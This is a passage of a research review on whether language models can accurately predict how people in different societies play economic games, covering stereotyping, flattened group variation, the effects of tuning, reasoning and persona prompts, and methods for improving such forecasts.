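The 16-city experiment would be an excellent test because it used the same procedure in every city and the results varied widely. No published study seems to have tested whether a model can predict how the cities differ. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* used data from this experiment but compared its models only with the students in St. Gallen. No study seems to have tested model predictions of how public goods contributions vary by country, with or without punishment. Researchers may not have used the 75 ultimatum results from 25 countries as a benchmark either.

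Researchers could easily test a model on the sixteen cities by giving it the rules and the name of each city in a prompt, then asking for average contributions with and without punishment. The difference between the two would be the most informative result, because a model that predicts that punishment raises contributions everywhere would do well for Boston and badly for Athens.

The results have been public since 2008, so the test should also include cities where nobody has run the experiment yet.

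## When is a prediction a stereotype?

People farther from the equator tend to trust others more, but GPT-4o predicted that they trust others less. This mistake is a stereotype only if many people believe the same thing. A model can also be wrong because of a confusing prompt, or because it gives much the same answer for every country. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the model predicts for each society, what people there did, and what people elsewhere believe they do.

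### Comparing predictions with beliefs

Suppose players in a game either cooperate or don't, and we have results from four countries. All the numbers here are invented.

| Country | Measured cooperation | What outsiders believe | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 45% |
| Q | 40% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 45% |
| R | 60% | 40% | 43% | 58% | 55% |
| S | 40% | 60% | 57% | 42% | 55% |

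We can't tell from countries P and Q whether a model relies on stereotypes. Outsiders are right about both, so a model that repeats their beliefs gives almost the same answers as one with accurate information about how people behave. For R and S, where outsiders are wrong, Model A's predictions are stereotypes because they are close to what outsiders believe, while Model B's are close to what people did.

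Model C is slightly less accurate than Model A, with an average error of 10 points compared with 9. But its errors are unrelated to what outsiders believe, so removing popular beliefs from its training text would not correct those errors.

With more countries, researchers can estimate the influence of behavior and belief together by fitting the equation

*m* = *a* + *u* × *h* + *v* × *f*

where *m* is the predicted average for a country, *h* the measured average and *f* the average belief among outsiders. The constant *a* absorbs any general tendency to predict too much or too little. For Model A, *u* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.9. For Model B they are 0.9 and 0.1, and for Model C both are zero. A low *u* with a high *v* indicates stereotypes.

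The equation can mislead when outsiders are mostly right, because belief and behavior are then correlated and their influences on the model's predictions are hard to separate. Noise in the measured averages makes this worse. If each average comes from 20 or 30 players, outsiders' beliefs may contain information about the society that the averages lack, and even a perfectly accurate model's predictions will appear to depend on belief.

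None of the model studies described so far measured all three quantities. For example, the GPT-3.5 agents playing as members of small-scale societies offered more than half on average in all five societies with field data. These high offers fit a popular image of tribal people who share everything. But nobody asked outsiders how they think the Machiguenga play, so the offers could just as well come from the wording of the prompt.

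### What people believe about other nations

People's beliefs about other nations can be badly wrong. Angela Dorrough and Andreas Glöckner tested such beliefs in *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation* (2016), with representative samples from Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States. According to the Max Planck Society's *Clichés about nations govern our actions*, 1,200 people took part online. They played a prisoner's dilemma once, knowing only their partner's nationality, and said how cooperative they expected the partner to be.

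People in different countries largely agreed about which of six nations were more cooperative, and these expectations were the best predictor of participants' own choices. But the expectations correlated negatively with actual cooperation, so on average they were less accurate than a random ranking. For example, participants often expected the Japanese to be very cooperative, which they weren't, and expected little cooperation from Israelis, who were quite willing to cooperate.

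A negative correlation across only six countries could easily arise by chance, so it does not show that popular beliefs are usually the reverse of the truth. The agreement among participants is harder to dismiss. It shows that many people can share a belief that does not predict behavior, which is the situation the test for stereotypes requires.

What people expect of one another can also change how they behave. The Max Planck Society suggests that the Japanese participants cooperated less because they expected little cooperation from others. The same people might behave differently with partners they trust, so the study doesn't show that outsiders are wrong about how the Japanese treat one another.

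*In Wrong Anticipation* (Goerg, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) reports on an investment game that 400 students in Germany, Israel and Palestine played across borders. Some of the students' beliefs about foreigners were accurate and others were not.

People misjudge their compatriots too. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (*Global Evidence on Cooperation*, 2025) ran the same two-player game with more than 50,000 people in 125 countries. Cooperating cost a player money, but if both players cooperated, a climate charity received a donation. Worldwide, 69% cooperated. The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) reports that people expected a rate 22 points lower, and that they underestimated cooperation in 124 of the 125 countries.

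GPT-4's forecasts of dictator games, by contrast, were too optimistic. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4's optimism came from popular belief. Researchers should therefore test for stereotypes using differences between countries and treat an error in the overall level of the forecasts as a separate problem, which the constant *a* in the equation accounts for.

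People who underestimate how much others cooperate may still know something about how cooperation differs between countries. Andre and colleagues found more cooperation in countries where people expected more of it. This may be because people know their compatriots, or because those who expect cooperation are more willing to cooperate themselves. Insiders' and outsiders' beliefs can differ greatly in accuracy, so a study of stereotypes has to specify whose beliefs it uses.

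### ChatGPT as a person from twenty countries

Yuan, Che and colleagues (2024), in *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT*, told ChatGPT to imagine being an ordinary person from one of 20 countries, including Japan, Germany, Kenya and Colombia. It then completed eight tasks, including the ultimatum game, third-party punishment, a gambling task, a moral dilemma and the trust game, in which one player sends money that grows on the way and the other decides how much to return. The researchers asked everything in English and repeated each task ten times per country. They specify ChatGPT 3.5 only for a separate set of questionnaires, so they may have used a different version for the games.

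ChatGPT's choices differed significantly between countries in seven of the eight tasks. The exception was a fishing task about how much to catch and how much to leave for later generations.

ChatGPT's behavior was most strongly related to culture in the ultimatum game. It offered less money to people from more collectivist countries, meaning those where people put the group's interests above the individual's. The correlation between collectivism and the amount offered was −0.74. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT treats people in collectivist cultures as less concerned with fairness.

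Real ultimatum offers don't show this pattern. Collectivism is the opposite of individualism, so if ChatGPT were right, people in individualist countries would offer more. In the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues combined, each extra point on Hofstede's 100-point individualism scale was associated with an average offer 0.0093 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.028. The average offer in a country that scores 90 would therefore be about 0.7 percentage points lower than in one that scores 20. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 4.5 percentage points lower to 3.2 higher, so the data are compatible with a small effect in ChatGPT's direction but not a large one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures of culture and only partly overlapping sets of countries.

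ChatGPT's association between collectivism and low offers therefore looks like an error, but nobody has shown that it is a stereotype. Yuan and colleagues did not ask people what they believe about collectivist countries, and even researchers disagree about what to expect. Oosterbeek and colleagues predicted lower offers from individualists. Marini and Ulivieri describe one argument that people in collectivist societies give more because they care about the good of the group, and another that people in individualist societies give more because giving makes them feel good. If ordinary people are as divided as researchers, ChatGPT isn't repeating a common belief.

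Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any difference between countries as a stereotype. By that definition, a model that perfectly predicted how students in Boston and Athens punish one another would be counted as stereotyping, but not one that gave the same answer for every country. Their comparison includes no measured behavior for these tasks, so it can't distinguish knowledge of a country from prejudice about it. The significance tests on the GPT-3.5 agents had the same weakness.

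The correlations also need more caution than they receive. Four cultural scales and eight tasks give 32 possible correlations, of which one or two should be significant at the 5% level by chance. The ultimatum result is stronger than most chance findings, since its p-value of 0.002 is close to the 0.0016 threshold that a strict correction for 32 tests would set. But Yuan and colleagues also report a "high" correlation of 0.40 between third-party punishment and relational mobility (how easily people form and leave relationships), although its p-value is 0.196.

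Judging from the reported p-values, only about 15 of the 20 countries had a collectivism score. With 15 countries, the 95% confidence interval for the ultimatum correlation of −0.74 runs from −0.91 to −0.37, so the relationship could be very strong or fairly modest. The correlation also doesn't show how much the offers differ. It could be the same whether ChatGPT offered half a unit less or three units less in the most collectivist country than in the least.

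The result is also weak evidence about current models. Models often give conflicting predictions about how countries differ, so a newer one might show no association or the opposite one.

### How ChatGPT treated foreign partners

Yuan and colleagues ran a second experiment in which ChatGPT played an ordinary person whose partner came from one of the same 20 countries. In the ultimatum game, it offered an average of 6.1 of its 10 units. It offered more to partners from countries with faster economic growth (a correlation of 0.71) and larger populations (0.56). In the third-party game, it gave up more of its own money to oppose unfairness in countries with larger populations (0.47) and higher savings rates (0.54). The partner's nationality made no difference in the trust game or the fishing task.

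How ChatGPT played as a person from a country was unrelated to how it treated partners from that country. Its low offers when playing as a person from a collectivist country therefore don't mean that it is less generous toward people from such countries. Researchers have to test the two separately.

The test for stereotypes doesn't apply to these partner results, because an offer to a Nigerian is not a prediction of what Nigerians do. The results are better compared with how people treat the same partners, and people discriminate too. In the 2016 study of six nations, players favored their compatriots and people from poorer countries. *Cross-national willingness to share* (2025), by Vanessa Clemens and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 6,182 people from 25 nations divided a made-up currency with people from each of those nations. They shared with foreigners, but not equally. The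 University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026) reports that participants had more positive attitudes toward people they considered similar to themselves, and that conflict between countries also mattered.

ChatGPT's generosity toward people from fast-growing countries may partly reflect the same preference for poorer partners that humans show, since countries such as India and Kenya are both fast-growing and relatively poor. To test this, researchers would need to have people and the model play the same game with the same partners.

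Similar work with newer models has the same gap. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (February 2026) describes a trust game in which GPT-4.1 faced partners with different personas. The researchers modeled its behavior as a function of how warm and how competent each partner seemed, two dimensions that psychologists use to explain stereotypes. They used GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for people because its overall behavior in the game had closely matched human behavior. But a model can match people's average behavior and still treat particular kinds of partner very differently than people do.

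### When everyone in a group is alike

A model can predict a group's average correctly and still misrepresent the group by making its members too similar. Researchers call this *flattening*. It appears as a spread ratio below 1 within the group.

Suppose people in one country give 40% on average and people in another give 44%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both. If gifts follow a bell curve, a random person from the second country gives more than a random person from the first about 56% of the time, so nationality tells us almost nothing about an individual. Now suppose a model gets both averages right but shrinks the standard deviation to 2 points. The 56% rises to 92%, and the model's predictions wrongly imply that nationality is a strong guide to how much an individual gives.

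DeepSeek-V3's answers varied almost this little in the July 2025 tests without personas.

The best evidence on flattening comes from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They studied 16 American identity groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, using 3,200 human participants and four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B). In July and August 2023, each model produced 100 answers per group to open questions about topics such as immigration and life in America.

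All four models gave less varied answers than the human participants did, on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to cover only three of them. For example, the models often described all non-binary people as struggling with having their pronouns ignored. The participants disagreed about pronouns, and some used more than one set.

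Even at a temperature of 1.4, when GPT-4 was producing nonsense, its answers varied less in meaning than people's did.

This study also comes closest to comparing prediction, behavior and belief. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to, such as a White person answering as a Black person. The genuine answers stand in for measured behavior, and the imitations for outsiders' beliefs. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson then used six measures of similarity to check whether each of the four models' answers were closer to the genuine answers or the imitations.

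When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of the border. The pattern was less consistent on political questions, where it appeared in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people. It was absent when the models were asked to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively.

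These results come from groups within one country and from written answers rather than decisions about money, so we can't use them to predict how a model will divide $100 when asked to play as a Kenyan. They do show that the comparison is practical. Researchers studying economic games could have Kenyans play for themselves, ask people elsewhere to play as they think Kenyans would, and compare a model's choices with both.

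Groups can look even more distinct when the prompt specifies their motives. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Dubedy had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor persona played 37 rounds on average, compared with 1.1 for the rich one. Every session by a poor or middle-income persona was longer than any by a rich one.

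Such complete separation isn't good evidence that GPT-4.1 stereotypes the poor, because Dubedy's prompt told the rich persona to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor persona to take calculated risks. The separation would be extraordinary among real people, but the experiment had no human players for comparison. A fairer test would state each persona's income and leave out the instructions about risk.

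### Can a stereotype be accurate?

Dorrough told the Max Planck Society that "there can often be some truth in stereotypes". If a common belief about a country is correct, a model that repeats it will predict well, and criticizing the model for stereotyping would mean criticizing it for an accurate prediction.

In the 125-country experiment, Andre and colleagues found more cooperation between strangers in more individualist countries, and less in countries with a history of tight kinship. ChatGPT's low offers when playing a person from a collectivist country might therefore reflect a real difference in how people treat strangers, applied to a game where that difference doesn't appear.

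A belief can also get the direction of a real difference right but overstate its size. A model that repeats the belief will then exaggerate the difference, as most models did with family ties and altruism in the simulated Global Preference Survey.

The strongest reason for doubt is that beliefs about nations don't seem to reliably get even the direction of a difference right, as the results for Japan and Israel show. So we can't assume that a model's prediction is partly true just because many people would agree with it.

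To tell whether a particular model's predictions are stereotypes, researchers would need measured behavior, outsiders' beliefs and the model's forecasts for the same game in the same countries. The game has to be the same because even the human results depend on which one people play. Cooperation in the 125 countries ranged from 28% to 92%. But *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* describes a prisoner's dilemma, played by 18,411 people in 2018, in which cooperation was between 36% and 45% in six of the countries ChatGPT had to imitate: China, Brazil, Australia, Argentina, Colombia and Canada.

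The most useful countries for this test would be those where outsiders hold confident but wrong beliefs. A model that placed Japan near the top of the six nations and Israel near the bottom would be following those beliefs. The test would be easy to run, but new countries would provide better evidence, because these results have been public since 2016 and the model may have seen them in training.

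Comparing predictions for two games would help identify stereotypes even where outsiders' beliefs about a group are correct. Based on the human data, cooperation between strangers should rise with a country's individualism, while ultimatum offers should hardly change. A model that has learned how people behave should predict both patterns, but one that has learned only that collectivists are unfair to strangers will predict low cooperation and low offers in collectivist countries.

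## Why do the predictions go wrong?

A model can be wrong about a society for several reasons, which should produce different errors. Something that raises predicted generosity in every society alike doesn't change how the societies rank. But GPT-3.5's agents ranked the Tsimané and the Hadza in the wrong order in the dictator game, and the simulated Global Preference Survey was poor at comparing countries. Those mistakes must have a cause that affects some societies more than others.

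Experiments show that extra training, step-by-step reasoning and persona prompts all change how models play, but they do not show that these factors cause the errors about particular societies. The evidence linking those errors to training text is only correlational. The explanations that models recall famous results or play without real stakes are mostly conjecture.

### Who wrote the training text?

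People in rich, connected countries write a large share of the text that models learn from. Anthropologists, journalists and travelers write most of what is online about the Hadza, a small-scale society, so a model may learn what outsiders find striking about them but little about how they would divide a day's wage.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to World Values Survey questions, sampled 1,000 times per question, with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a score for cultural distance from the United States, those with greater distance tended to resemble GPT less (a correlation of −0.70).

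A test of thinking style gave a similar result. GPT picked which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, go together. People in WEIRD populations more often pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

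Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely reason, but did not test this. A country's resemblance to GPT correlated even more strongly with income per head (0.85) than with cultural distance. The people who rate a model's answers during training could also produce this pattern if their values are closer to those of rich countries.

Most of these questions also asked GPT to answer for itself. A model that answers like an American by default might still forecast Ethiopian answers well, just as an American can know a lot about Ethiopia. One task came closer to a forecast by asking GPT to list ways an average person might complete "I am...". GPT mostly gave personal traits, as WEIRD people do, and few family or social roles.

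The simulated Global Preference Survey did specify respondents' countries. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* used population and the number of internet users as rough measures of how much text a country produces, but accuracy was associated with economic development and digital infrastructure instead. The error in the models' national averages was about 0.1 standard deviations smaller where income per head was ten times higher.

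This is evidence against the idea that models make better predictions for countries with more writers. But the number of internet users is a poor measure of useful text, because much of what people post never reaches a training set and foreigners write much of the text about some countries.

The models could predict individuals better in richer countries even if they had equally good information about every country. Their predictions about individuals depend mainly on age, gender and math skill, and in the real survey, men and women differ more in richer countries (a correlation of 0.64 with income per head). Better predictions there therefore don't show that wealth itself makes a country easier to predict. However, larger gender differences would not explain the smaller errors in national averages.

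*Beyond WEIRD* helps separate wealth from culture because it compared Americans with people in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are also rich. GPT-4's simulated answers tended to correlate less well with real ones in the two Gulf states than in the United States.

The amount of text can't be the whole explanation either, because models also have trouble with France. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) had eight models answer a survey of cultural values, first with no country named and then as people from each of six countries. Naming the country brought seven of the eight closer to the real scores overall. But when answering as French people, all eight scored closer to the United States than to France, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and the French company Mistral's own Mistral Large. With no country named, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek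 differed from China's scores by more than 40 points per scale on average. Luther and Brown conclude that the training data matter more than the developer's home country. Their results are good evidence that the home country doesn't determine a model's answers, but they did not test the effect of the training data by varying it.

A model's skill in a language doesn't reliably help either. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) tested Google's Gemma models and several generations of OpenAI models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Across the two families, it found no consistent relationship between how well a model handled a language and how closely its answers matched local opinion.

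Some recent results for Americans look very good, but at least one is less impressive than it sounds. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, published in May 2026, GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. If 70% of people prefer one of the two lives, a model that picks it is right 70% of the time, but two random people agree only 58% of the time.

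A better test of the text explanation would compare societies with similar incomes but very different amounts of writing by their own members. If a lack of such writing causes the errors, the model should predict behavior more accurately in the society with more of it, and its errors about the other society should match what outsiders believe about that society.

### Does tuning make models too nice?

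After pre-training, developers tune a model so that it gives answers people approve of. If raters like fair and helpful answers, the tuned model may predict what people think they should do instead of what they do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, describe the effect of one common kind of tuning with the formula

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*reward* / *β*)

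where the reward is the score for an answer and *β* sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. A smaller *β* allows a bigger change. Here is what happens to a dictator's gift with invented probabilities and rewards:

| Gift | Before tuning | Reward | After tuning, *β* = 1 | After tuning, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 0 | 11% | 2% |
| Less than half | 40% | 1 | 33% | 17% |
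| Half | 25% | 2 | 56% | 81% |

Tuning of this kind makes a model's answers more generous and more alike. In the dictator game, most models without a persona give answers that are too generous and too similar.

Shapira and colleagues tested the effect of tuning with 120 pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after tuning. They gave the models the history of a game and compared the probability each model assigned to each possible choice with what people had chosen. The data covered 10,050 decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma.

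The untuned model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In a separate set of games that people played only once, the tuned model predicted better in 57 of 71. Within the bargaining game, tuned models predicted better in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but untuned models predicted better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people follow norms fairly closely at the start, then respond to each other in ways that raters are less likely to approve of, such as retaliating, bluffing or building a reputation.

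This fits the failure of most models to reproduce the decline in public goods contributions over ten rounds. It is weaker evidence that tuning causes the errors in the dictator and ultimatum games, which usually have one round. In games that people played once, tuning also moved predictions closer to the game-theoretic solution, which isn't the same as predicting kinder behavior.

The study is also limited for this purpose because its main score is a correlation, which can't show whether a model overestimates people's generosity overall. It did not include the dictator game or compare countries.

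Tuning also moves different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined whether models put cultural norms or personal preferences first. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, toward personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward norms. This may help explain why OpenAI's mini models became less cooperative from one version to the next while Google's Flash models became more cooperative.

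It is therefore well established that tuning changes how accurately models predict people, but only plausible that it causes the excess generosity in their predictions. Researchers could test this by asking tuned and untuned versions of the same model about the same societies. If tuning is the cause, the untuned version should predict smaller gifts and more variation within each society. If the untuned version ranks the societies just as badly, something other than tuning causes the ranking errors.

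### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Many newer models reason step by step before they answer. Working through the payoffs in these games can lead to the selfish textbook solution, so reasoning could push predictions in the opposite direction from tuning.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o chose whether to contribute to a public good in a single round. It contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Part of this drop may come from the content of the steps, which GPT-4o wrote itself. In one example, the last step included the instruction to "ensure self-interest".

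They also compared models with and without built-in reasoning, running each game 100 times:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Average dictator gift | Runs with a public goods contribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 99% → 93% |

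Generosity was lower with reasoning in every row, but most rows compare two different models, which may also differ in other ways. Claude is the cleanest comparison because both results come from the same model, with and without extended thinking, and Claude's public goods contributions hardly changed.

Reasoning made all four models less generous in the dictator game, which brought them closer to people, who give 28% on average. In the public goods game, it moved two of the models from nearly full cooperation to very little, while people are usually somewhere in between.

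*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found much more free riding among reasoning models in a public goods game where players could join an institution that punishes.

The textbook explanation fits responders less well. A selfish responder accepts any positive offer, so reasoning should lower the models' minimum acceptable offers. But the minimum was 22% of the money for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 10% for DeepSeek-V3.

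Evidence from inside one small model also suggests that careful reasoning can favor fairness. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) identified patterns of activity in Llama 3.1 8B that differ depending on whether it plays a generous or a selfish person. It then tested whether each pattern was more active during tasks that need quick associations or tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Patterns that promote words such as "split" and "equal" were mostly associated with the reasoning tasks, whereas patterns for self-interest were associated with both.

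Reasoning clearly lowers many models' own contributions. These experiments don't show that it makes forecasts less accurate, because a model can calculate that keeping the money earns the most and still predict that most people will share it. Researchers could test this by asking the same model for its own choice and for a forecast, with reasoning on and off. If reasoning moves the model toward the textbook solution, its forecasts of both offers and smallest acceptable offers should fall in every society.

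### Do persona prompts call up a typical member?

A persona prompt describes a kind of person, and a model may respond with whatever seems most typical of that kind. Its predictions would then vary too little within each group and exaggerate the differences between groups.

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 small open models five personality descriptions, from very considerate to ruthlessly selfish. Each model then played a €40 ultimatum game. Proposers could offer half or €8, and responders had to accept or reject an offer of €8.

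Models exaggerated the effect of personality on offers. They offered half in 91% of runs when given the most considerate personality description and in 17% when given the most selfish. Among people sorted by a personality test, the share offering half fell from 90% to 34%, so the difference was about a third larger in the models. Some models always offered half as a considerate person and always offered €8 as a selfish one. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 were even more all-or-nothing.

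The personality descriptions had little effect on whether models accepted offers. Models accepted the €8 offer in 69% of runs with the most considerate personality, 92% with the middle one and 75% with the most selfish. Five of the 17 models accepted it every time. Personality accounted for 37% of the variation in offers but only 4% of the variation in responses.

The models' average acceptance rate was 80%, almost the same as the 81% among people. This similarity isn't enough to show that the models responded like people, because people's responses changed a lot with their personality. The paper contradicts itself on whether selfish people accepted the €8 more or less often than others.

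The models' explanations did change as the personalities became more selfish. The models wrote less about fairness and cooperation and more about gain, even when they played the responder. These explanations could therefore mislead a researcher who reads them to check that a persona works.

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters less when the payoffs are explicit, as they are for a responder choosing between €8 and nothing. A simpler possibility is that the personality descriptions give the model less guidance on responding to offers than on making them. Under the most considerate description, the model has to put fairness and cooperation above personal gain, which almost specifies the right offer but leaves it much less clear whether to accept €8. A selfish person could take the money or reject it out of spite.

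When the researchers spelled out what each personality implied for the payoffs, responses started to follow the descriptions, but in all five models tested they also moved further from the human acceptance rates.

Cultural profiles could have the same weakness. A profile may mention that people share food without indicating which offers they would refuse, and refusals differed greatly between societies in the field data. This is conjecture, because the 17 models played personalities rather than members of societies.

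Persona prompts can also fail because the model already gives generously without them. In the dictator game, Llama 3.1 8B gave 46% with no persona, 49% with a generous persona and 22% with a selfish one. A prompt describing a generous society may therefore have little visible effect, even if the model interprets it correctly.

Comparing role-play with forecasts would show how much of the error comes from the persona. If a model gives the same amount every time it plays a Tsimané villager but forecasts a realistic range of gifts for the village, it can predict how much people differ, and the error comes from the persona. If the forecast is just as narrow, switching from role-play to forecasts won't help.

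### Could models be repeating famous results?

The Machiguenga are probably the best-known case in this field. A model could have learned that they offer about 26% without learning anything that helps it predict offers in other societies. Its predictions would then be accurate for famous societies but not for the rest.

So far there is little sign that the models are recalling published results from their training text. GPT-3.5's Machiguenga agent was the least accurate of the five, and the models in Horton and colleagues' tests did not reproduce a study that was almost certainly in their training text. Larger models may memorize more, so these results don't rule out recall in newer ones.

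A model might also recall the textbook solution to a game. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* describes human play as that solution plus a correction, which arises because people can't calculate everything:

human choice = textbook solution + *δ*

According to this theory, models retrieve the solution to a famous game without calculating it, so their *δ* is close to zero. They should therefore offer almost nothing in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game. Yet the paper's own review of earlier studies concludes that models divide money more equally than people do. If those models are repeating something, it is more likely the well-known finding that people favor even splits.

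Qwen3-32B is a better example of possible recall, because in Bin Tareaf's tests it seemed to follow the well-known human threshold of about a third rather than the payoffs.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* proposes four tests, including rewording a game to check for recall. Researchers could also give a model a society's name without a description, then the description without the name. The model needs the name to recall a published result, and the description to apply what it has learned about how a way of life affects offers.

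The Tsimané provide another check. In the dictator game, they gave 32% of the stake in the first field round but 41% in a later study. A model that still predicts 32% when the prompt describes the later study is probably repeating the first result.

### Does it matter that nothing is at stake?

The lack of real stakes could explain some of the excess generosity in models' role-play. Machiguenga proposers were dividing real money with a neighbor, but a model has no use for money and has no neighbors. People also gave more when the money was imaginary in the German study that Capraro and colleagues used.

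The model's lack of stakes can't explain why GPT-4's forecasts of giving in dictator games were also too high, because a forecaster doesn't need anything at stake to predict what other people will do.

A prompt can also leave out what the game means to the players. Orma players contributed as they would to a *harambee*, their community collection, but nothing in the rules alone would point a model to that custom. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that context affects models' choices. Most of the models they tested split money equally, and the models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people's in similar experiments. When the researchers hid the social context, the models' choices moved toward maximizing payoffs. This shows that models respond to what a game appears to be about, but doesn't establish that they can identify what it means in a particular place.

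Without that local meaning, a model may treat every game as a test of general generosity. In a study of Llama 3.1 8B, researchers strengthened the internal patterns linked to giving in the dictator game and then had the model play other games. Its public goods contributions, its ultimatum offers and the smallest offer it would accept all rose. All three fell when the researchers weakened the same patterns.

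Human societies don't differ along a single scale like this. The Hadza, for example, refuse low offers but rarely punish on someone else's behalf. The Llama experiment shows only that one internal change can affect several games at once. Whether naming a society has the same effect is still unknown.

Researchers could use the Orma results to test whether a model's predictions go wrong because it lacks information about what a game means locally. They could have the model predict Orma play in the public goods and ultimatum games, then repeat the predictions after explaining that players called the public goods game "the harambee game". If missing local meaning caused the errors, the explanation should lead the model to predict that wealthier Orma contribute more in the public goods game but don't make higher ultimatum offers. If the model instead predicts more generosity in both games, it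 has treated *harambee* as a general cue for generosity.

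## What makes the predictions better?

Most remedies for these errors add human data to the prompt or to the model's training. But a method that needs a lot of data about a society is of little use where nobody has done fieldwork. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Human data it needs | What researchers tested it on | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a forecast instead of a choice | None | Economic games | Players from over 50 countries, pooled |
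| Name the country | None | A values survey | China, France, India, Iran, Japan, United States |
| Describe the culture | Written descriptions only | Ultimatum and dictator games | Five small-scale societies |
| Build personas from survey answers | Answers from individuals in that society | Other survey questions | Ten places, including Ghana, Jordan, Colombia and Moldova |
| Build personas from measured behavior | Paid choices by individuals | The ultimatum game, played by other people | Personas from the United States only |
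| Train the model on human choices | Hundreds of thousands of choices or more | New people, sometimes new tasks | No results by country |
| Build personas from theory | Choices in a related game | New games | No results by country |

Outside rich countries, researchers have tested most of these methods only on survey answers or not at all. The main exception is describing the culture to the model, which moved GPT-3.5's answers closer to people's but still ranked the small-scale societies in the wrong order.

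### Changing the request

The easiest way to improve the predictions is to ask the model to forecast how people will play. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared asking a model for its own first move many times and collecting the answers with asking it once what share of people would make each choice. It scored both methods by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted choices would have to move, on average, to match the human ones. Choices run from 0 to 100, and the scores are averaged over seven games.

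| Model | Repeated choices | One forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 9.4 |

All 13 general-purpose models tested both ways matched the field data better when they forecast people's behavior than when they made the choices themselves. In the dictator game, all nine commercial models had the same distance from the field data, 25.8, when they made choices, almost certainly because each gave away the same amount every time. The models' forecasts apparently reflect much more information about how people differ than their choices do.

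The human players all used MobLab, a platform for classroom games. Results from MobLab have been public since 2024, so the models may have seen some of them. Because the benchmark pools players from different countries, it also can't show whether the models can correctly predict differences between countries, such as Kenya and Japan.

Naming the country in the prompt, called *cultural prompting*, is just as easy but less reliable. In December 2025, Luther and Brown added up the gaps between models' scores and the real national scores on Hofstede's six cultural scales. When the prompt named the country, the total gap across eight models shrank by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but grew by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Llama 3.1's scores moved further from the real ones for five of the six countries.

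Large errors remained even where the predictions improved. DeepSeek-V3.1's total gap fell from 1,037 points to 792, which is still an average error of 22 points per scale. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 spread the countries furthest apart, and Luther and Brown think the two models overshot.

### Personas built from survey answers

A country's name leaves the model to guess what people there value. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, replaced the guess with real people's answers to the World Values Survey:

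1. They took ten questions that researchers use to map cultural values and had a model write a one-sentence description for each possible answer, such as "You..." followed by a view on religion or authority.
2. They drew real respondents from a country and turned each person's ten answers into ten sentences.
3. They gave a model each persona with a new survey question and read off the probability of every possible answer.
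4. They averaged the probabilities over all the personas to predict the country's answers.

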